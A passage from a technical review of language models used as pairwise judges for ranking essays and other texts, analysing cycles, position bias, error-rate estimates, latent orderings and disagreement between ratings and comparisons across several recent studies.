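| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

These values of ζ correspond to cycles in 2% to 5% of groups of three. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four sets. Qwen had the most on every set except the single adults, where DeepSeek had more. Yet Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs on all four sets. Its lead is about 0.001 on the young people and the patients, too small to mean anything, but 0.045 on the families. A judge can have more cycles and a steadier ranking if it repeats the same contradictory answers.

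Pokharel and colleagues also recalculated both measures on random subsets of the items. As the subsets grew, agreement between runs rose, but the share of cyclic groups stayed flat, whereas in the simulation it had fallen towards zero as the list grew. They conclude that language models' mistakes do not become rarer as the items get further apart in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

The flat line does not support this conclusion. Three items drawn from a random subset are three random items from the full list, so the average share of cycles is the same at every subset size for any judge, including one that follows Bradley-Terry exactly. The share fell in the simulation because each added item extended the range of strengths. When neighbouring items differ by 0.3 in strength, three neighbours form a cycle 23% of the time, and three items spaced ten places apart do so 0.5% of the time.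 Most items in a long simulated list are far apart, whereas adding households to a sample fills in roughly the same range.

The flat line does mean that the check needs few calls. A school could compare all the pairs among 30 randomly chosen essays, using 435 calls, and get an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate for the whole list. Pokharel and colleagues suggest doing this before the main ranking. If ζ is high but two runs disagree, they advise collecting more comparisons. Their claim that no amount of extra data will help if ζ is low is too strong, because independent mistakes average out over more opponents, as in the example with a 10% error rate.

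The experiment did not compare the rankings with the nurses' urgency levels or the official housing scores, so it cannot show which kind of consistency goes with accuracy. The software may also have added contradictions of its own. The models' short explanations sometimes contradicted their stated choice, so a second model read each reply and extracted the decision. For the housing data, the second model was told to identify the household that should get transitional housing, but the judge had been given a different question.

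### What asking in both orders does to cycles

When the judge sees each pair in only one order, position bias alone can produce cycles. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from 2024 and earlier compare every pair among 100 search passages in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the two answers conflicted.

Strict cycles were rare, with models averaging between 10 and 105 per query out of 161,700 groups of three, or less than 0.1%. Contradictions involving ties were much more common, at 2.6% to 6.0% of groups. In 82% to 96% of all contradictions, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred C to A.

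Such a pattern need not be a mistake. If C is slightly better than B and B slightly better than A, the judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, yet still detect the larger difference between A and C. A person comparing weights by hand would give the same answers.

The size of the position bias did not predict the quality of the ranking. Llama 3 70B strongly favored the second passage, with an average bias of 0.46 out of a maximum of 0.5, while GPT-4's average bias was 0.04. Yet the two models scored almost the same on the 2019 search set, 72.4 and 72.0, and Llama had an eighth as many strict cycles as GPT-4.

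Zeng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds a worked example to the prompt, showing that the right answer stays the same when the passages are swapped. This nearly eliminated Llama 3 70B's bias, but GPT-4's grew from 0.04 towards the second passage to 0.40 towards the first. The second remedy averages the log-odds from the two orders. In the earlier example, C's chances of 90% and 40% give log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. Their average of 0.90 corresponds to 71%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 65%. If position shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every pair, averaging them cancels the bias exactly. The second remedy raised NDCG@10 by 1.3 to 4.2 points on all seven models.

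To address the remaining contradictions, they merged rankings from several models. With heapsort, a list merged from six models by counting places was less sensitive to the starting order than any single model's list. With bubble sort, the merged list was more sensitive than five of the six individual lists. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also estimates how reliable each judge's comparisons are before pooling them.

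### Contradictions that cost little

Contradictions should do little harm to the ranking if most come from pairs the judge can barely separate. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tests this with six small judges on two sets of 200 texts. One set contains reading passages that teachers had compared in pairs for how easy students would find them. The other contains essays by tenth-grade students on whether to use software that reads facial expressions. People had graded these essays from 1 to 6.

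Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its answers into a ranking. The table shows how often the judge chose the same item in both orders, for all pairs and for the quarter of pairs that people had placed furthest apart. The last column in each group gives the Spearman correlation with the human order.

| Judge | Passages, all pairs | Passages, far pairs | Passages, correlation | Essays, all pairs | Essays, far pairs | Essays, correlation |
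|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 90% | 0.69 | 79% | 85% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 96% | 0.83 | 73% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 92% | 0.76 | 78% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 97% | 0.79 | 83% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 46% | 0.68 | 34% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 96% | 0.83 | 84% | 95% | 0.74 |

When the two reading passages in a pair were swapped, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings were about equally close to the teachers' order. Whenever Gemma changed its verdict, it had picked the first text both times. Those two answers cancelled out, so the ranking depended on the pairs where the difference between the texts was large enough to overcome the bias. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders on 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the furthest apart.

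The direction of the bias depended on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini gave contradictory answers, it picked the first text 97% of the time on the reading passages and 3% of the time on the essays. The bias also reversed between tasks for both Ministral models. A correction measured on one task could therefore worsen results on another.

After combining both orders, Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles from any judge in the groups of three they examined. Almost all the contradictions consisted of two ties and one clear preference. Their frequency rose and fell with the rate of changed verdicts, so counting them added little information.

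Under the Bradley-Terry model, a changed verdict on a close pair has little effect on the ranking. If two texts differ in strength by Δ, the logarithms of the probabilities of the two possible answers differ by exactly Δ. When Δ is near zero, the two answers are almost equally likely, so reversing the verdict barely changes the fit. When Δ is 3, the expected answer is about 20 times as likely as the other, so a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake. When texts are ranked by win counts, the damage a wrong answer does to the overall order is also proportional to the distance between the two texts.

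Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The correlation with the human order dropped sharply as more of the disagreements fell on pairs far apart in that order. The differences in correlation shrank when the judges were more accurate, and also when they guessed on close pairs instead of systematically disagreeing.

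Across the experiment's 12 data points (six judges on two sets of texts), consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlations were weaker for the other measures, at 0.56 for consistency on all pairs, 0.25 for consistency on close pairs and −0.61 for contradictory groups of three. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant. Twelve points are too few to rule out moderate effects, so the overall consistency rate and the contradictory groups may well carry some information about accuracy.

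A school without marks cannot measure consistency on far pairs, because people's rankings determine which pairs are far apart. This consistency also partly measures accuracy, because a judge that ignored the qualities people care about would often have trouble separating those pairs and give inconsistent verdicts on them. The school could instead use pairs that the judge itself ranks far apart, but a judge that sorted by length would easily pass that test, and Brocai and Becker did not try it.

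Repairing cycles did not improve rankings either. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 news articles, asking about each pair three times. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed cycles, depending on the judge, and between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge produced cycles in two thirds of the articles.

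A low rate of cyclic groups can still affect many articles, because eight summaries form 56 groups of three. Llama 3.1 70B's rate of 0.8% means nearly one cycle for every two articles. Cycles scattered at random would affect about 36% of articles, and the observed figure was 33%. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. Its rate of 4.1% would have affected about 90% of articles if the cycles were scattered at random, but only half had any. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 groups were cyclic, which gives a ζ of 0.15 and is more than the average of 14 that coin flips would produce.

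They then ranked the eight summarization systems by win rate, and again after reversing the fewest answers needed to remove every cycle. The reversals left agreement with the human order unchanged for two of the four judges, raised it for one and lowered it for the other, each by the equivalent of one pair of systems.

Mistral Small's ranking had a Kendall coefficient of only 0.07 with the human order, although its average ζ was about 0.89. Llama had the fewest cycles of the four models, but its coefficient of 0.57 was lower than GPT-4o-mini's 0.71. These coefficients are imprecise because they are based on only eight systems, but nearly cycle-free answers did not guarantee a good ranking.

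### Estimating the error rate without a reference

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) tried to estimate the judge's error rate from its own answers. An earlier study of journal articles, *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025), called ranking with Gemini's comparisons "faintly scalable".

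The method assumes that every answer is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the others. The judge sees each pair in both orders. A text gains a point if it wins both times, loses a point if it loses both times, and does neither if the answers conflict. With 100 texts and no mistakes, the scores would be 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Real scores are closer to zero. Li measures the total gap between the real and error-free scores, simulates that gap for error rates from 0 to 50%, and picks the rate whose simulated gap best matches the measured one.

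For GPT-4.1 mini comparing 100 famous short poems, the estimate was 13.0% in each of three runs. Six models had estimates below 20% on slogans, poems and academic abstracts, except Gemini 2.5 Flash on slogans and abstracts. On paragraphs of random or invented words, where there is nothing to judge, estimates were between 20% and 50%. Changing the prompt had a large effect on the estimates. For example, writing it in Chinese more than doubled the average estimate for Qwen2.5 72B. All six models are now outdated.

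Li's estimated error rate of 13% for the poems does not fit the method's own assumptions. Two answers conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε) for an error rate ε. At 13%, answers should conflict on 23% of pairs, but GPT-4.1 mini's answers conflicted on 39%. A 39% conflict rate implies an error rate of about 27%, twice Li's estimate. Under the same assumptions, the share of conflicts can never be more than twice the error rate, but Li reports shares more than 2.9 times the estimated error wherever that estimate is below 20%.

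The most likely cause is that the mistakes are spread unevenly. If conflicts fall mainly on close pairs, they barely change the sequence of scores, so a method based on that sequence detects few errors even when the count of conflicts is high. Brocai and Becker measured this pattern directly.

Li's estimates describe how far a judge's choices depart from its own order. If two judges shared one true order and each had an error rate below 20%, their rankings would correlate above 0.95 after each compared every pair of 100 slogans. The highest correlation between any two of the six models was 0.34, and the second highest, between DeepSeek and Grok, was 0.30. Each model's preferences among slogans were fairly consistent, but they differed from those of the other models.

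Li also concludes that rankings from comparisons become less reliable as lists grow, because each item is less likely to get exactly the right score. With a 10% error rate and each pair compared in both orders, the best of ten texts has a 15% chance of winning every comparison, and the best of 100 has less than one chance in a billion. But a school does not need exact scores, and an essay's relative place becomes more accurate on a longer list because it has more opponents.

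### When the judge has more than one order

So far, this report has treated cycles as errors in judging a single order. Kendall pointed out in 1955 that a preference may depend on several factors at once, and that one reason to use paired comparisons is to let such effects appear.

Suppose the judge compares essays on argument, evidence and style, and picks whichever is better on at least two. The essays rank A, B, C on argument; B, C, A on evidence; and C, A, B on style. Then A beats B on argument and style, B beats C on argument and evidence, and C beats A on evidence and style. The judge has applied its rule correctly each time, but no ranking of the three essays agrees with all its answers.

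In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models each compare every pair among 50 items many times, using four prompt wordings and both presentation orders. The four tasks asked which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Only the first two tasks have correct answers.

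The first test checks whether one score per item, plus independent random noise, could have produced the answers. In that case, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this rate, and in nearly every combination of model and task it was larger than sampling luck alone would produce. The shortfall remained significant for one prompt wording and one presentation order at a time, so position bias and wording do not explain it.

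In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

Answers can fail the test without containing a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the answers fail because 70% is below 90%, but the order A, B, C still agrees with the majority on every pair. A failed test means that the chance of winning does not depend only on the difference between two scores.

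To find a model that does fit, Chawla and colleagues used a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Each of the judge's answers is modeled as coming from one of up to five orders, drawn according to fixed weights, or, with some probability, from a coin flip. Each order has its own set of strengths. The table gives the effective number of orders, which is 1 when a single order has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads.

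| Judge | Who to hit | Half-lives | Jokes | City size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

One order was enough, or nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. The fit did not converge properly in four others, including two of the seven results for jokes. Estimates close to five orders are also doubtful, because the method recovered up to four orders well on simulated data but did worse with five.

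Adding orders to a mixture improves its fit to the answers it was built from, so the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single order in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and for the people in the car's path. The gains were small or absent for jokes and city sizes, even though the fit had found several orders for most of the language models. The extra orders in those two tasks may mostly reflect noise.

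People's answers to the moral question also split into several orders. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women, and the next, with 26%, to doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B followed a single order, which correlated with the largest human order at 0.68. The human answers came from many people who disagree, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model can behave like such a group because it learned from many authors.

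A model can also have several orders because it is wrong about the one true order, as happened with US cities ranked by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest, 3rd in two of its orders, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main one. Of the groups of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% failed the test, compared with 5.7% of all groups. A single order can be inaccurate too. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models had only one order for half-lives because they had learned too little about the subject to form several conflicting ones.

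### Telling noise from a real cycle

Repeating the questions distinguishes cycles caused by random variation from cycles in the judge's underlying preferences, provided that the answers vary independently. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then prefers A to C 69% of the time. With one answer per pair, the results form a cycle 22% of the time. If the majority of 15 answers decides each pair, they form a cycle 8% of the time, and this rate keeps falling with more answers.

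Now suppose the judge answers each question by argument, evidence or style, chosen at random, and that these criteria rank A, B and C in the three orders from the earlier example. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. One answer per pair produces a cycle 33% of the time. Taking the majority of 15 answers per pair raises this to 76%, so in this case more answers make a cycle more likely.

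A language model set to give its most likely reply may return the same answer 15 times, which would make any cycle look permanent. The repeats should therefore alternate the order of the two essays and vary the wording of the prompt, as Chawla and colleagues did. Checking a cycle of three essays this way takes 45 calls. A school needs to check only the cycles where the order matters, such as one among the candidates for a prize.

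If a cycle disappears when the comparisons are repeated, it is noise between similar essays, and any order of the three is nearly right. If it persists after the essays' positions are swapped and the prompt is reworded, the judge is not applying one order to those essays. A correct order may still exist, since the model that misplaced Denver was wrong about a plain fact. Essay quality combines several criteria, so the better remedy is to have the judge rank the essays separately on argument, evidence and style. The school then has to decide how much each criterion counts, which the single prompt left to the model.

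## Tests of whether ratings and comparisons agree

Repeating a comparison checks a judge's comparisons against each other. A school can also have the judge both rate and compare its essays, then see whether the two methods favour the same ones. Researchers who tried this found that the methods often disagreed, and much of the disagreement was on pairs of nearly equal texts.

### When the lower score wins

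An essay can get a lower rating than another and still win the direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ratings and comparisons disagree on about 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared the two answers in both orders. If those two comparisons conflicted, the software recorded a tie.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the ratings and comparisons disagreed on 23.3% of pairs. This figure includes pairs where only one method gives a tie. For example, both answers may get a 4 while the comparison picks one of them, or the ratings may be 4 and 3 while the comparison ends in a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues do not separate these cases from reversals, where the comparison picks the lower-rated answer.

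Ties probably account for a large share of the disagreement, because a five-point scale gives many answers the same score. In the GPT-5 test described earlier, ratings tied on 59.8% of pairs and comparisons on 3.9%. By the *TrustJudge* definition, the two formats would disagree on at least 55.9% of those pairs, even if the lower-rated answer never won a comparison.

The proposed fix, probability-weighted ratings on a 100-point scale, makes ties rarer. The table shows the share of pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed.

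| Judge | Ratings as written | Simple weighted ratings | *TrustJudge* ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Using the probabilities produced most of the improvement, and the rest of the method added at most 1.6 points. The last column is an upper limit on reversals because it still includes some ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, the answer with the lower weighted rating won the comparison in at most 15% of pairs.

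Anyone copying the method should use the formula for weighted ratings given earlier. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* raises e to the power of each probability, although the text describes using logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. With 100 possible values, this makes the weights almost equal, so a judge certain of 90 would give a score of about 51, and a judge certain of 50 would give about 50.5.

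The repair made the formats agree more often but did not make the ratings much more accurate. On the five-point scale, the new score was closer to the human-checked reference than the plain rating was in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. On the 100-point scale, the range was 52% to 55.6%.

A second repair, for comparisons, also reduced contradictions with little gain in accuracy. It adds up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) over the two orders in which a pair of answers can be shown, then picks the outcome with the highest total. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of groups of four answers containing a contradiction fell from 7.2% to 1.9%, while accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

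The rate of disagreement also depends on the judge and the question. Ratings and comparisons by DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason, disagreed on 58.8% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary version. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. In another test, three models judged answers to 120 questions separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness, and their ratings and comparisons disagreed on 46% to 52% of pairs. Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 52%, more than double its rate for overall quality, though the questions differed.

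The choice between rating and comparing may matter more when a school has its judge rank essays separately on argument, evidence and style, because two essays are more likely to tie on a single criterion than on overall quality.

### Fifty verdicts on the same two answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose pairs of answers that would be hard to tell apart. Each of 29 questions had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and both were good. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which newer models have since replaced. For each question, each judge compared the two answers 50 times and rated each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

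The average ratings of the two answers to a question differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still usually named a winner. Of their verdicts, 13.6% disagreed with the majority verdict for the same question.

The instability was concentrated in a few questions. For each judge, more than 20% of verdicts were in the minority on eight questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. When the software always took the most likely reply instead of drawing one at random, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

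Yagubyan argues that comparisons show differences that don't exist, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the ratings. But that test checked whether GPT-4o-mini's answers scored higher or lower than GPT-4o's across all 29 questions. It would have found no significant difference if each model had written the better answer to about half the questions, even if every pair had a clear winner.

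A better check is to compare the gaps with the noise in the ratings. Repeated ratings of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the averages of 50 ratings for two equally good answers would differ by about 0.1 points by chance. The observed gaps were about two and four times that size, so the judges did rate the two answers in many of the pairs slightly differently.

Single ratings are also less steady than the comparisons were. If two answers have a true gap of 0.36 points, one rating of each would favour the wrong answer about a third of the time, counting ties as half. The small, steady gaps in this experiment are visible only because each score averages 50 ratings, which a school would rarely collect.

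The prompt also let the judge answer "tie" instead of choosing, and this was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three questions.

The stable verdicts are also hard to interpret. Yagubyan says that the software shuffled the order of the answers between runs, but also that "A" stands for the answer shown first. If both are true, a judge that replied A 50 times in a row was choosing the first answer whatever it contained. Of the 25 unanimous verdicts from the two judges, 21 were for A. If A was instead always the same text, those verdicts were steady preferences.

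A single verdict matched the majority vote of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and 11 verdicts were needed for their majority to match it 95% of the time. A school ranking many essays would still do better to use the ten extra calls to compare essays with new opponents.

### What a forced choice adds

A *forced choice* makes the judge pick one of two options. Two equally good essays might both get a 7 when rated separately. In a forced choice one of them has to win, and how much harm this does depends on what decides the winner.

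Picking a winner at random between two near-equal essays does little harm. In random pairing, an essay in the middle of the list still wins each comparison with a probability of one half, so these random verdicts add no variation to its score beyond that from the random choice of opponents. When the judge has compared all pairs, one arbitrary verdict barely changes the scores.

Position can also decide the winner, in which case asking in both orders gives each essay half a point. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that models use position to express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000.

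Averaging the two orders counts the $3,000 case as 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this averaging, a single score per option predicted held-out choices much better. They call the behaviour a learned strategy, but an ordinary position bias would look the same, because a small, constant push towards option A decides a choice only when the two options are nearly equal. Averaging is the right correction under either explanation.

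Search passages show a similar pattern. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared pairs of passages of different relevance, presented in both orders, and the two answers conflicted on 24% to 45% of pairs. Conflicts were more common when the relevance grades were closer, but the worse passage rarely won in both orders. The judges' confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong, so it was no help in finding the doubtful verdicts.

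The harmful case is when the model picks a winner for an irrelevant feature, such as length or a confident tone, because neither swapping the order of the two items nor repeating the comparison reveals this.

A test on school essays suggests that comparing items of equal quality does not help the ranking. When Brocai and Becker left out the 28% of essay pairs with equal human grades, the correlation with the human order rose by between 0.01 and 0.06 for all six judges. Part of the gain may come from using the human grades to decide which comparisons to leave out, which a school without grades could not do.

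### Rewriting the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much irrelevant features affect ratings and pairwise comparisons. The researchers first built pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Each of 400 prompts contained a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer to each prompt, and software checked that it followed all three rules. GPT-4 then rewrote the answer to sound more confident, complex or flattering while still following the rules.

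Four open models judged the answers and were told to consider only the formatting rules. The comparison prompt allowed a tie, and the software combined each judge's probabilities from both orders of the two answers.

The second experiment used existing chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. The researchers recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing one in one of the three styles. They told o3-mini to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. The judge then compared the pair again, and the researchers counted how often it switched to the rewritten answer.

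| Judge | Ties on equal answers, ratings | Ties on equal answers, comparisons | Losing answer overtakes, ratings | Losing answer overtakes, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of ratings. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the larger models were no less affected than the smaller ones.

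The 35% figure probably overstates the harm. Nobody checked whether the rewritten MT-Bench answers were no better than the originals, and a clearer or more confident explanation may be a better answer to an open question. Tripathi and colleagues also compared the rewrites only with the originals, not with a neutral rewrite, so the figure includes any effect of rewording itself. The formatting test avoids the first problem because software can check whether an answer follows the rules.

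Ratings may also resist distraction partly because they are coarse. If a confident tone raises the judge's opinion of an essay by a fifth of a point, a whole-number rating will usually hide the difference, but it would also hide a real advantage of the same size. Tripathi and colleagues used probability-weighted ratings, which should almost never tie exactly, so tie rates of 85% to 93% mean that either the judges put nearly all their probability on one number or the software rounded the results.

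A third experiment shows that coarseness is not the whole explanation. The researchers paired answers that followed all three rules with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Ratings and comparisons both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded confident, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules. The ratings stayed almost as accurate, so they could still detect a single broken rule.

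### From one flipped pair to a ranking

One flipped pair barely changes a ranking of 100 essays. What matters is how many opponents an essay overtakes because of its style.

The flip rates give a rough estimate of how far a confident rewrite could move an essay up the ranking. An essay in 60th place loses to the 59 essays above it. If the rewrite reversed 35% of those losses, the essay would win about 21 more comparisons and rise to about 39th. At the 9% flip rate for ratings, it would rise to about 55th. These estimates assume that essays behave like the MT-Bench answers and that no other essay changes.

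If the judge favours a confident tone, it will partly rank pupils by tone unless they all sound equally confident. Comparing each essay with more of the others would not remove this bias.

Tripathi and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by Elo score, then rewrote all the answers from the three lowest-ranked models in a more confident tone. Those models climbed sharply in the ranking based on pairwise comparisons. They moved less in the ranking based on ratings, for which the researchers counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner.

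The ranking from ratings was steadier but not clearly better. It placed GPT-4 among the bottom three of the six models, although people generally regarded GPT-4 as the strongest.

### What the ties hide

The strongest argument for comparisons is that many tied ratings hide real differences, as GPT-5's did in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. When GPT-5 directly compared pairs that had tied ratings but different reference scores, it was right 66% of the time if the reference scores were close and 94% if they were far apart.

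On close pairs, 66% accuracy is better than guessing, but about a third of the judgments are still wrong. A school that used comparisons to break ties would get a better order than by drawing lots, but many neighbours would still be in the wrong places.

The advantage of comparisons was less certain with more than two answers. The same study had judges choose the best of four answers. Ratings achieved 21% of the gain that perfect choices would bring over random ones, and comparisons achieved 51%, but the comparison data were incomplete for almost every question. In a stricter test that compared all six pairs of answers and counted the tokens used, comparisons did worse than ratings for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.

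Some of the conflict between these studies comes from the items they chose. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of equal items, so picking any winner was a mistake. Most of the GPT-5 ties involved answers that the reference did separate, so picking a winner was usually better than calling a tie. A list of 100 essays contains both kinds of pair, so ratings will tie some essays that a teacher could separate, and comparisons will pick winners between some that a teacher would call equal.

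Tripathi and colleagues recommend ratings for tasks with a clear criterion, such as following instructions or giving correct answers. Yagubyan recommends collecting both ratings and comparisons. If the comparisons produce a consistent winner but the average ratings are equal, the school should check whether the winning essays share a feature such as length before it trusts the order.

### Rankings with no correct order

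Essays have at least a rough correct order, so a tie rule mainly affects close pairs. Some lists have no correct order, and there the rule can change the whole ranking. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show this in *Mind the Gap*, where 24 language models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice.

The researchers obtained two rankings from each model. For the *stated* ranking, they asked which value in every pair should generally take priority, using five wordings. For the *revealed* ranking, the model chose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and the researchers converted the wins into ranks with Elo ratings. They then measured the rank correlation between the two rankings.

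They ran the questions first as forced choices and then with two more options, "equal" and "it depends". The software left these neutral answers out of the rankings. The models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time in the stated questions.

Allowing neutral answers only in the questions about stated values raised the correlation between those values and the models' choices in dilemmas for most models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Whether a model appears to act on its stated values can therefore depend on which answers the researchers allowed.

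The answer format also affected whether more capable models had better-matched rankings. Among the 16 models with a score on a standard capability index, the correlation between capability and how well the rankings matched was 0.58 when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers. It was −0.2 with forced choices throughout and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed throughout, and neither of these differs significantly from zero.

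The fall to zero may reflect noise rather than a change in the models' values. When a model answers "it depends" to most dilemmas, few decisive choices remain, and a ranking built on them is mostly noise. Mahajan and colleagues could have kept all the data by counting neutral answers as half a win, as most Elo and Bradley-Terry software does with ties, but they rejected this because it would produce too many tied ranks. With only 16 values, chance also moves a correlation by about 0.26 in either direction, so the results for a single model are imprecise.

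A school has a milder version of this problem when its prompt doesn't say whether argument or style matters more. Whether the judge is allowed to call a tie then affects which pupil ranks higher, so the school should decide whether to allow ties before it sees the results, and publish that rule with the ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models make forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. The largest models produced cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of groups of three events. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed nearly the same when the researchers reworded the question, relabelled the options or put long passages of software code before it. In all these tests, the model had to choose one of two options, so they do not show whether its ranking would be the same if it could also answer "equal".
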